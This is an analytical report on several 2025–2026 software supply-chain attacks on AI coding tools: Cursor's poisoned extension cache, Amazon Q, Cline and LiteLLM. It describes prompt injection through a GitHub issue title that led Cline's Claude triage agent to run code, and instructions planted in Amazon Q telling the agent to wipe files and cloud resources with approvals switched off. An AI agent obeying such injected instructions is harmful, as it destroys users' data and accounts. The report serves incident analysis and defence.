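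Removing the extension didn't undo the changes. The code left scripts elsewhere on the computer that retried the connection about once a minute and started again after a reboot. The attacker's key also stayed on the list. Cursor got the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which made the connection useless, and published cleanup scripts. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) also explains how to find and remove the backdoor and, according to Heaton, lists every file and startup entry to delete.

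None of the actions Cursor described involved the AI model behind Claude Code. The attacker added a fairly conventional malicious program, and any popular extension with the same permissions could have carried it.

### Whether a signature check would have caught the swap

The file that the attacker changed no longer matched its digest in Open VSX's signed manifest. The attacker couldn't have signed a new manifest without Open VSX's private key, and nothing in Cursor's account suggests they had it. So it seems an editor that checked Open VSX's signature would have rejected the altered copies, though this depends on where the editor gets the signature and the public key.

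If the editor had come with Open VSX's public key built in and refused any extension without a valid signature, the altered copies would have failed to install. This is true even if the signature came from the same cache as the extension, because an attacker who can replace a signature still can't forge a valid one. The built-in key would also have been safe, since Cursor says it ships the editor from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never accessed.

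Even with this arrangement, an attacker could serve an old version of the extension, perhaps one with a known security flaw, along with that version's genuine signature. But in October the attacker added new code, which this arrangement would have prevented.

If the editor instead downloads the public key along with the extension, the check provides very little protection. The attacker could have created a new key pair, signed the altered extension with the private key and put the public key in the cache. The altered extension would then have passed the editor's check.

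Some marketplaces add their own signature, and the protection it gives depends on when they sign. If Cursor's servers signed each extension when it arrived from Open VSX, before caching it, the signature would not match a copy swapped in later. If they signed the cached copy when a user requested it, they would sign the attacker's version, and the editor would accept it even with the correct public key built in.

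An attacker who can write to a cache may also be able to delete a signature. This defeats the signature check in any editor that installs unsigned extensions, with or without a warning. Allowing them is understandable, because a strict rule also blocks genuine extensions whenever something goes wrong with their signatures.

Some of Cursor's users had run into that problem eight months earlier. In *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers*, a thread on Cursor's forum from early 2026, a user called acamp reported that Cursor 2.5 would not install Microsoft's Python extension in a development container, an isolated environment that holds the tools for one project. The part of Cursor that runs inside the container tried to check signatures with *node-ovsx-sign*, the open alternative to Microsoft's module, but had shipped without it. Some of the signature files it downloaded were also unreadable.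 Cursor stopped installing the Python extension and removed related extensions it had already unpacked. Cursor 2.4 did not have the problem.

A Cursor employee replied that signature verification was new "(and I thought, still disabled behind a feature flag)". A feature flag is a switch that lets developers ship a feature without turning it on for everyone. The company released a fix within a few versions, and users confirmed that it worked. The thread doesn't describe the fix. Cursor could have added the missing module or let installations continue without a check, an option acamp had suggested. Either change would have ended the complaints, but only the first would have left a working check in place.

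So in February 2026 at least some copies of Cursor tried to check signatures, apparently sooner than the employee expected, and refused extensions when the attempt failed. It is unknown whether Cursor enforced the check on Windows and Mac computers in October, or where the editor got its public key.

Cursor's clean-up instructions make sense only if the altered copies could install and run. If they did, the editor can't have been consistently enforcing Open VSX's signature with a key that the attacker couldn't replace. It may have skipped the check or accepted a missing signature. Or it may have run a check that the attacker could pass by replacing the public key, or one that relied on a signature Cursor's servers had made after the swap. These would need different repairs. Turning on a skipped check could be enough, but not if the editor then accepted a key from the cache.

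### Corrections to the first reports

Phorion found the backdoor, and its report of 30 October described a compromise of the "official" Claude Code extension. Users did receive the malware under the official name, but readers could easily conclude that somebody had broken into Anthropic. Hall also wrote that Cursor had pulled the npm and VS Code releases of version 2.1.313 from their registries, which could suggest that the malware had reached those registries too. According to Heaton, some early commentary said outright that attackers had hacked Anthropic.

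In its first notice, published the day before Phorion's report, Cursor had already said that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. On the morning of 30 October, the security company Socket published *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), its own examination of the registries' records and the first claims about distribution. According to the headline, the extension had been on Cursor's marketplace.

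*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Microsoft then said neither its own marketplace nor Anthropic's npm package had ever distributed the altered copies. Microsoft added that Anthropic had confirmed that nobody had compromised its own systems. Here Microsoft was only passing on Anthropic's word about its own security, but it was in a much better position to know what its own marketplace had distributed.

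Cursor's account is probably the best evidence that Anthropic was not at fault, because Cursor blamed its own systems and described how the altered extension reached users without Anthropic's involvement. But most of that account came two weeks after the attack. On 11 November, Heaton wrote that nobody had yet explained how the attacker got access to the marketplace, and Cursor published its explanation two days later.

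Cursor also had to correct its description of the altered files. Its first notice named only version 2.1.313 and gave two digests, one for the Mac package and one for the Windows package. The revised notice, from 11:30 a.m. Pacific time on 30 October, added version 2.1.312 and gave four digests. Cursor moved the original Windows digest to version 2.1.312 and dropped the original Mac digest. A security team that had searched only for the first two digests would have recognised one of the four altered packages.

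Cursor doesn't explain the differences. The revised notice was also more useful because it included a digest of the added code itself. It repeated the first notice's advice to look for traces the code leaves behind, such as the label on the attacker's key. Searching for that label would have worked for both versions from the start. Hall also recommends looking for the key itself, since an attacker can easily change a label.

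### What Cursor changed

On 29 October, Cursor removed the altered copies and then took the whole extension marketplace offline. It checked the other extensions, found no further tampering, rebuilt the marketplace and reopened it. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and it blocked that attempt.

The longer-term changes in Cursor's November statement mostly concern credentials. The company deactivated the key it had given Fireworks, ended Fireworks' access to all shared data and now runs its AI models elsewhere. It replaced every credential in its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. It also now scans all its code repositories and some other internal data for secrets. Scanning agent traces before sharing them could prevent a repeat of the first step of the attack, but Cursor doesn't say whether it does this.

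Cursor also limited the network locations from which a credential works, where its service providers allowed it. In the October attack, the attacker got from Fireworks to the marketplace by using one valid credential after another, presumably from unauthorized computers. A location limit could have made the stolen cache credential useless on the attacker's own machine. It would do less against an attacker who had already taken over a computer inside Cursor's network.

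Cursor's list of completed measures doesn't include a regular comparison between the cache and Open VSX. Cursor confirmed once, after the attack, that its other extensions were authentic, and it could make such a check routine because Open VSX still has the originals. Every few minutes, a program outside the cache could compute the digest of each stored extension and compare it with the digest of the file on Open VSX. In October this might have exposed the swap within minutes instead of 11 hours, without any change to the editor, if the stolen credential didn't also let the attacker interfere with the comparison.

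## Amazon Q Developer and the unreviewed commit, July 2025

In July 2025 an outsider got instructions for deleting users' files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The outsider changed the source code, which Amazon's own systems then built and published, whereas the attacker on Cursor's marketplace altered a finished file. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), people had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions.

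### How a pull request exposed a token

The extension's source code is public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Many projects automatically build and test each proposal before anyone reads it, so the maintainer can see whether it works. AWS used its own build service, CodeBuild, for this.

Building a pull request usually means running an outsider's code, as with Open VSX's nightly job. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a later investigation of the same service, explains that CodeBuild needs GitHub credentials and by default keeps them in the build environment's memory. An attacker could therefore open a pull request containing code that searched the memory during the build and copied the access token, even if no maintainer accepted the pull request. Wiz notes that attackers had earlier done something similar through tj-actions/changed-files,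 a component of many GitHub build workflows.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness to AWS. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used it. In bulletin AWS-2025-016, AWS (2025) confirmed that an attacker had extracted the token for two repositories. One holds the source of both AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code and the Amazon Q extension, and the other holds a library that connects .NET programs to AWS.

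The stolen token was "inappropriately scoped", according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-015. It had permissions that a stranger's build should never have been able to use, including permission to commit code. A token that could only read the public repository would have been of little use, because anyone can read it.

### From the commit to version 1.84.0

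Public GitHub records show much of what the attacker did next, and Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* puts them in order. On the morning of 13 July, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), a user called lkmanka58 complained in the repository that Amazon Q was deceptive and useless. That evening the same account made two commits about 20 minutes apart.

In one commit, the attacker put the harmful instructions into a backup copy of a source file, outside the main branch from which Amazon built its releases. The other commit changed the packaging script on the main branch to download the backup and replace the genuine file with it.

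The script made the swap only when building a release version, so tests of ordinary development builds used the genuine file and couldn't have detected it. This was build-time injection, but unlike the SolarWinds attacker, this one didn't need to break into the build machine. The instruction to make the swap was in the packaging script in the public repository, where anyone could have read it, but someone who read only the extension's own code on the main branch would have missed it.

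Koi says the replacement file came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi reproduces contains the address of AWS's own repository. A tool that watched the build for connections to unfamiliar servers would probably have allowed this connection. The attacker also gave the commit the same description as a harmless commit from another account.

Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained the malicious code, at 20:29 UTC on 17 July. According to AWS, the release included the code automatically.

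### Why the later checks passed

The upload to Microsoft's marketplace came from Amazon, so the marketplace had no reason to reject it, and the registry signature was valid. A provenance attestation, if there had been one, would have correctly named Amazon's repository and build workflow. All these checks rely on the assumption that Amazon wanted to release whatever was on its main branch, but since 13 July the branch had contained code that Amazon did not want to release.

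The best chance to stop the attack came before the commit reached that branch. Matt Moore of the software security company Chainguard told The Stack that measures such as robust branch protection, a set of rules about who can change a branch and whose approval they need, might have made the attack impossible. The repository's rules aren't publicly known. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, listed how the commit reached the main branch among the unsolved parts of the case. The repository may not have required a second person's approval, or the stolen token may have been exempt from that requirement.

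The change that removed the attacker's code on 18 July had three reviewers. Zenity Labs looked at other changes from around that time and found that this was not the norm.

### Instructions instead of malicious code

When the extension started, the attacker's code tried to launch the Amazon Q command-line tool, a separate program for using the AI agent from a text terminal. The code passed the agent instructions in English to delete the user's files, then find AWS credentials on the computer and use them to delete cloud resources. It also chose settings that approved all the agent's actions in advance and stopped it from asking the user anything.

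Ordinary destructive malware contains its own deletion code, which a scanner may recognise from an earlier attack. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that in this case the AI agent was supposed to produce the deletion commands itself. The extension contained instructions asking for the deletion and code to pass them to the agent. Legitimate AI coding extensions also contain written instructions for a model and start AI tools, so a scanner can't treat either as a sign of malware.

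A scanner could search for the AWS commands named in the injected prompt, but the attacker could have left them out and relied on the agent to know them. The settings that switched off approval might have been a better warning, because legitimate extensions have less reason to use them.

Microsoft's virtual-machine test could expose this kind of attack only if the machine had the Amazon Q command-line tool installed and signed in to an account. This release is not a fair way to judge that test, because the instructions never reached the agent and nothing was deleted.

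PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, notes in its entry on the technique that an attacker who relies on an AI agent gives up some control, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. It might refuse or stop halfway. Koi instead emphasises that an agent could find a developer's credentials and use them immediately, while ordinary malicious extensions can do only what they were programmed to do.

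Koi probably overstates the difference in power. With the editor's permissions, a few lines of ordinary code could also have deleted files and used stored credentials. The attacker made a similar point to the news site 404 Media. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, the access was enough to run deletion commands directly or install a program that steals information. The AI agent mainly made the harmful part harder to recognise.

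Some security specialists would therefore look for the attack on the user's machine. Itay Ravia of Aim Security told SC Media that editors and agents should have their own checks for malicious instructions, as another layer of protection when an extension has been tampered with. Such a check would scan the instructions when the agent received them, whichever file they came from.

### Whether the code ran

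AWS said that it had distributed the malicious code but that a syntax error kept it from executing. However, Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reported that some people had seen the code execute without doing harm. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentioned users who said it had been triggered on their systems with no visible damage.

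Both accounts can be right. Amazon supplied a more exact description for NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. According to this description, the added code ran on users' computers when the extension started, but the error kept it from successfully calling the command-line tool, so the AI agent never got the attacker's instructions. The mistake was probably in the call itself, because a syntax error in the extension's own code would normally have stopped Amazon from building it. Amazon rated the severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10.

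The attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose. SC Media quotes the attacker as calling it a defective wiper, meant as a warning to see whether Amazon would "publicly own up to their bad security". The code can't confirm that the flaw was intentional, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as a careless one. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, described the risk of deletion as low.

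On 23 July, Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, asked how Amazon could know that no customer had lost anything. The instructions told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, which Amazon couldn't read. This was a good objection at the time, because Amazon had offered no explanation, but it is weaker against the later account. If the call could never succeed, Amazon could establish this from the code without inspecting anybody's computer. AWS also published the digest of version 1.84.0, so anyone who had kept a copy could confirm that it was the right file and examine it.

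### AWS's account and the attacker's story

AWS's first bulletin, on the evening of 23 July, described only an attempt at a "potentially unapproved code modification". It also said that the incident had not affected any end users, according to iTnews. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to acknowledge that the extension had shipped with the malicious code.

The reported dates also conflict. Toulas wrote that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0, the next day. But the GitHub records date the removal of the attacker's packaging change to 18 July, and version 1.85.0 came out at 03:58 UTC on 19 July, about 31 hours after the altered version. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that AWS also changed its guidelines for outside contributions on 18 July.

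The records are better evidence than a news report's summary. They suggest that somebody at AWS knew of a problem five days before 404 Media published its story, but perhaps not how the attacker had got in. Users heard about it only after the story appeared. Quinn, who spoke with AWS several times that week, concluded in Last Week in AWS that the company's communication was by far the worst part of the affair.

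The attacker told 404 Media that they had opened a pull request at the end of June, from an account with no access to the repository, and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Koi and Quinn took this to mean that Amazon had approved and merged a malicious pull request. AWS's second bulletin offers a better explanation, in which the attacker needed CodeBuild to build the pull request but did not need Amazon to merge it. This fits the attacker's story fairly well, although AWS confirmed only that the token could commit code, which is less than full administrator access.

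Nobody outside AWS has identified the pull request. Zenity Labs searched GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository in June. The attacker may have used a different account. According to The Stack, attackers can also remove the harmful commit from a pull request once the automatic build has run, so a maintainer who opens it later sees nothing suspicious. It also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the attacker's activity, which made it harder for outsiders to check.

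Bargury put five questions to AWS through The Stack:

- When did the attacker steal the tokens, and through which pull requests?
- What permissions did the token have, and did they extend to AWS's other repositories?
- Which repositories had the weakness, and for how long?
- What had AWS asked GitHub to delete?
- How did AWS find the theft, so that others could run the same search?

AWS's bulletins only partly answer these questions. They name two repositories where the attacker got a token, but Bargury's research indicated that the weakness had affected more, and that AWS had probably found no signs of theft in the others. Someone with the same access could have put a less noticeable backdoor into a different AWS tool, and anyone who wanted to rule that out had to rely on AWS's own investigation.

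### AWS's repairs and the CodeBreach research

AWS replaced the stolen credentials and withdrew version 1.84.0. AWS also made it harder for code in a CodeBuild build to read the environment's memory, but warned that this was not a complete solution, because code in a build can access anything the build environment can. It advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, and to remove write permission from build tokens unless it was necessary.

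On 7 August 2025, AWS added a way to hold such builds back, according to its record of changes to the CodeBuild documentation. A project can require a team member to look at a stranger's code before CodeBuild runs it (AWS, *Pull request comment approval*).

The Amazon Q incident led Wiz to look for similar weaknesses. It found four AWS repositories that were meant to build pull requests only from approved GitHub accounts, identified by their ID numbers. But the filter accepted any account whose ID contained an approved one. If it allowed account 123456, it also allowed account 227123456.

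GitHub assigns account numbers in order, about 200,000 a day by Wiz's estimate. Any given six-digit ending comes up once every million accounts, or about every five days. Wiz registered many automated accounts at the right moment and got a number it needed.

Wiz then sent a pull request to the repository of the AWS SDK for JavaScript, a library that JavaScript programs use to work with AWS. The pull request fixed a real problem, but it also added a package that read the GitHub token from memory during the build. AWS's July protection did not cover the process that held the token. Wiz used the token to make its account an administrator of the repository, which would have let it approve pull requests and change the main branch. It stopped there and told AWS on 25 August, less than six weeks after the altered Amazon Q extension was released.

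An attack through this library could have been much worse. Wiz found the library in 66% of cloud environments, and AWS's own web console, where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within 48 hours, and improved the memory protection in September. Wiz published its findings on 15 January 2026.

AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to mistakes in particular projects' settings, not to CodeBuild itself. That is fair for the filters, but the incomplete memory protection was part of CodeBuild. Quinn, quoted in InfoQ (2026), counted it as the service's second major lapse in a year.

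AWS says it checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and found no sign in its logs that anyone except Wiz had exploited it. Wiz warns that GitHub credentials remain in a build's memory after the September changes, and that an attacker with a suitable Linux exploit could get around the protection. It recommends keeping untrusted pull requests out of privileged builds.

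## Cline and the publishing token that stayed active, February 2026

On 17 February 2026, somebody uploaded an unauthorised release of the AI coding assistant Cline to npm, using a publishing token that the company believed it had revoked eight days earlier. As with Amazon Q, the token had probably leaked from an automated build that strangers could influence. But at Cline, they could do so without proposing any code, by opening an issue (the form GitHub users fill in to report a bug) that an AI agent would read.

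Cline is an open-source project whose extension for VS Code and similar editors has about five million installations. It also comes as a plugin for JetBrains editors and as a command-line tool on npm. The unauthorised release affected only the command-line tool.

### An AI agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline's build pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a job that used Anthropic's Claude to triage, or sort and answer, new issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), explains that the job was vulnerable because anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, and Claude was allowed to run commands on the build machine.

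An attacker could therefore write a title that looked like part of the maintainers' instructions, a technique called prompt injection. In a test title, Khan told the agent to install a package before continuing its work. As in Open VSX's nightly job, the package's installation script would run automatically, before the agent could inspect it. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes commits in somebody's copy of a repository reachable through the original repository's address.

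Khan tested this first step on a separate copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline's job used, ran the code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. A model that ran the code less often would have given only limited protection, because an attacker could keep opening issues until one worked.

Cline acknowledges in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that the arrangement effectively let every GitHub user run commands on the build machine. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needed. A stranger might still trick such an agent into posting a silly reply, but not into running a program.

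### From the triage job to the nightly release

The triage job had few permissions. It could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the source code or publish a release. The only secret directly exposed to it was the key for Anthropic's service. However, it could write to the build cache, where a project keeps files that are slow to download or generate so that later builds can reuse them.

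According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, builds on the same branch share a cache, whichever job they belong to. Cline's triage job and its nightly release job, which published early test versions, both ran on the main branch. Khan notes that a job can write to the cache even if its settings never mention caching. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026), about a later attack on the JavaScript project TanStack, explains that even a "read-only" job could write to the cache because GitHub's permission settings don't cover it.

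The attacker first had to replace existing cache entries, which nobody can overwrite and the triage job wasn't allowed to delete. But when a repository's cache grows beyond 10 GB, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then store malicious ones under the same names.

Khan says this became much easier on 20 November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess entries immediately instead of once a day. In its announcement that day, GitHub (2025) offered projects more storage for a fee and said nothing would change for those that kept the default limits. Cline added its triage job a month later.

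The attacker also had to know which names the nightly job would look for. The job built each name from the operating system and a digest of the file listing the exact version of every package Cline depends on. That file is public, so anyone could work out the name. The digest may have given the maintainers a false sense of safety, because it covered only the list and not the stored packages. The job restored whatever files it found under a matching name.

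The nightly job started at about 2 a.m. UTC. Cacheract, a tool that Khan had published to demonstrate such attacks, hides a changed copy of the standard GitHub component that build jobs use to fetch source code in the cache entry. This component runs a clean-up step when the job ends. In a poisoned build, that step runs the attacker's code, which can read the nightly job's publishing tokens for the VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX and npm.

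*The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described this route between jobs almost two years earlier. At that time, an attacker could keep writing to the cache for up to six hours, even after the job had finished. GitHub first called this intended behaviour but stopped it around the end of 2024, according to Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. Attackers then had to finish the whole operation while the job was running, and by December 2025 Cacheract could do that automatically.

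### Why the nightly tokens could publish production releases

Cline protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production job didn't use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each release. But neither protection applies to a direct upload with a stolen token.

A token that could publish only nightly releases would have limited the damage, but Cline could not create one while its nightly and production releases shared the same names. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline published both extensions under the same publisher name. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both nightly and production releases of its command-line tool. Khan advised Cline to publish nightly versions under separate names, with credentials that worked only for those versions.

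### How the revocation missed the npm token

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the triage job within 30 minutes and started replacing its publishing tokens.

Cline successfully replaced the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, but on npm somebody deleted the wrong token. To confirm that the exposed token was gone, Cline checked npm's organisation-wide token page, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked, but that page didn't list it.

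Cline doesn't explain why the page left out the token, but the likely reason is that npm tokens belong to individual users. npm's *About access tokens* says that giving a token access to an organisation lets it manage the organisation's settings and teams, which is separate from permission to publish packages. A publishing token might therefore appear only in its owner's personal list, where npm's *Revoking access tokens* tells users to delete tokens. Users can also pick the wrong token fairly easily, because npm shows only the first and last four characters of each.

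A more reliable check is to try the old token on a harmless request that requires a login. If npm still accepts the token, the revocation has failed, whatever the token page shows.

Cline had a second chance to find the mistake on 10 February, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. It said it had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found nothing unauthorised, so users didn't need to do anything.

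The check of past releases may well have been correct, but it could show only that nobody had misused the tokens up to then. After the attack, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully. Cline maintains that it had already replaced the Open VSX token on 9 February, so the email's claim about Open VSX remains unexplained.

### Version 2.3.0

The unauthorised version, cline@2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. Version 2.3.0 was the current release for about eight hours.

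The attacker had changed only the file that describes the package, raising the version number and adding one script that ran during installation. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the one in version 2.2.3, so anyone who checked only the program file would have found the correct digest. The security company SafeDep also compared the two packages, in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), and found the same single changed file.

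The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on the user's computer. Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, warned that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to the computer. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, pointed out that the script neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack looked more like a prank. Likhith also mentioned a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the script specified the latest version.

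Plate's description better fits what happened to users. But the harm was small only because of what the attacker chose to install. The same script could have stolen passwords from every computer it ran on. Vulnerability databases reflect both views. The advisory rates the severity as low, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), which draws on reports from Amazon and Google, lists the release as malicious code.

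Likhith counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Plate gives 418,545 for all versions of the package over the preceding 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. So the attacker seems to have reached about as many people as normally downloaded Cline in that time. Some of the downloads would have gone to build machines. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

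Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after the upload, before analysing the script in detail. The release looked suspicious because an ordinary user account had uploaded it and it had no provenance attestation. Plate found that a nightly release from the same day had an attestation and had come through trusted publishing. Cline had evidently set up this safer method without turning off the older token-based one, so npm accepted the stolen token.

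### How Cline checked its earlier releases

Cline had to find out whether the thief had published anything else. Its audit covered the VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX, npm and the JetBrains marketplace from 21 December to 17 February. Other projects could use a similar procedure after a token theft.

The registry's own list of versions is the natural place to start looking for unauthorized releases, because an upload made with a stolen token won't be in the project's internal records. For every version of its extension on the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, including the nightly ones, Cline found a matching tag in the source repository (a label marking the commit that a release comes from) and the build run that had published it.

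Version 2.3.0 on npm shows what this check can catch. The registry listed the version, but no build run had published it.

Cline also downloaded and unpacked each of the other npm releases and compared the files with the source code at the corresponding commit. It matched the JetBrains plugin's releases to tags and successful build runs, even though the plugin has its own repository and credentials, which the weakness had never exposed.

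A tag doesn't help if an attacker has altered the commit it points to, so Cline also traced each commit on its main branch to a team member or a reviewed outside contribution. It found no unauthorised changes.

The audit is good evidence that nobody used the stolen tokens for other direct uploads, but weaker evidence that every nightly extension was clean, because a poisoned cache lets an attacker run code inside a genuine build. An extension altered that way would still have a proper tag and build run. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They occurred in the clean-up step at the end of the job, so they don't prove that the job stopped before publishing.

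Comparing the files, as Cline did for npm, could reveal such a change. But some files in a package, including Cline's main program, are created during the build and aren't in the source code. To check those, Cline would have had to rebuild them from clean source, which it doesn't mention doing in its post-mortem. Nobody has reported finding an altered nightly release.

### What is known about the theft

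Cline has confirmed that the attacker used the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. Cline says an attacker could have obtained the token through the triage job and the cache, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

There is good evidence that somebody tried it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used GH Archive to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. An account called glthub-actions, spelled with an "l" to resemble GitHub's name, had opened it in Cline's repository with a title very similar to those of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

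Khan didn't publish the weakness until 12 days after that, but had tested it on a public copy of the repository. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there. Khan says in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) that he or she tested only on the copy and that somebody else attacked the real repository.

The suspicious nightly failures began three days after the issue appeared and resembled the traces Cacheract leaves when something goes wrong. The issue probably led to the poisoned cache, which then allowed the tokens to be stolen. But the files that the attacker's package would have downloaded are gone, and no published record shows the tokens leaving the nightly job. Khan describes the triage job as only the most obvious way in.

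It is also unclear whether the same person uploaded version 2.3.0. Bargury's report attributes both the theft and the upload to glthub-actions with high confidence, but the working notes from the investigation, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list this as an open question because a third person could have obtained the tokens. The notes' position seems better supported, since nothing in the report directly connects the account to the upload almost three weeks later.

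Bargury thinks the attacker was probably looking for security flaws to report for a reward. Shortly before targeting Cline, the same account had tested a repository belonging to New Relic, a software company that had invited such attempts. The harmless payload also fits this explanation. But a researcher could have proved the flaw without installing software on strangers' computers.

Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, wrote that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. Cline had already removed the triage job by then, so the attacker must have obtained the token earlier. The stolen token still worked after the fix, and only revoking it would have prevented the upload.

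### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline hasn't replaced the AI triage job, and says that any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands. Build jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. This makes them slower, though Khan says only by a few minutes.

Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and has no long-lived npm tokens. When staff revoke a credential elsewhere, they must test it or match its fingerprint instead of relying on a management page. The company was also setting up a process with deadlines for answering security reports and hiring outside firms to examine its build pipeline.

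In its post-mortem, Cline described less protection for the VS Code extension than for the command-line tool, though the extension has far more users. Cline replaced the extension's publishing tokens and was looking for safer alternatives to its automation credentials in general. It didn't mention moving nightly releases to a separate publisher name, so a token stolen from the nightly job might still work for production releases.

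GitHub changed the cache itself only after the May 2026 attack on TanStack, in which a job that outsiders could trigger poisoned a release job's cache. In June, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that jobs outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. Anyone could trigger Cline's triage job by opening an issue, so the rule would have covered that job and blocked this route to the nightly release.

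Jobs that start on a schedule or after a commit to the main branch can still write to the cache. An attacker who gets malicious code into one of these jobs, perhaps through a package it downloads, could pass that code to a release job that uses the same cache. GitHub advises projects to treat restored cache contents as untrusted.

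## LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner, March 2026

On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. The attacker used a valid publishing token, as in the Cline attack a month earlier. Five days before the upload, attackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline, and the token leaked through it.

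### A library that handles many providers' keys

Each company that sells access to language models has its own interface, so a program written for one usually needs changes to work with another. LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and others. Developers can load it into their own programs or run it as a proxy, a server that relays requests from all of an organisation's programs to the models.

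In either case LiteLLM needs API keys, the secret strings that providers use to identify and bill a customer. An organisation that runs the proxy may store the keys for all its providers there, and NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) points out that an attacker who gets into the proxy can reach all of those accounts. NetSPI put LiteLLM's downloads in the month before the attack at 95 million.

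Many people who have LiteLLM on their computers never chose to install it, because it came as a dependency of an agent framework or editor plugin. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM.

### From Trivy to the publishing token

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service.

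In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses in their own pipeline. It downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and all its steps shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two registries for Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program with everything it needs. The malicious Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token during a routine scan.

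The scanner did not need the publishing token. If LiteLLM had run the scan in a separate environment, the malicious Trivy would still have run, but it would not have found the token. Developers easily overlook this risk because a build tool's code doesn't end up in the product. An attacker who compromises a popular build tool can get into many companies' pipelines at once. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had already passed through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal GitHub account and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI.

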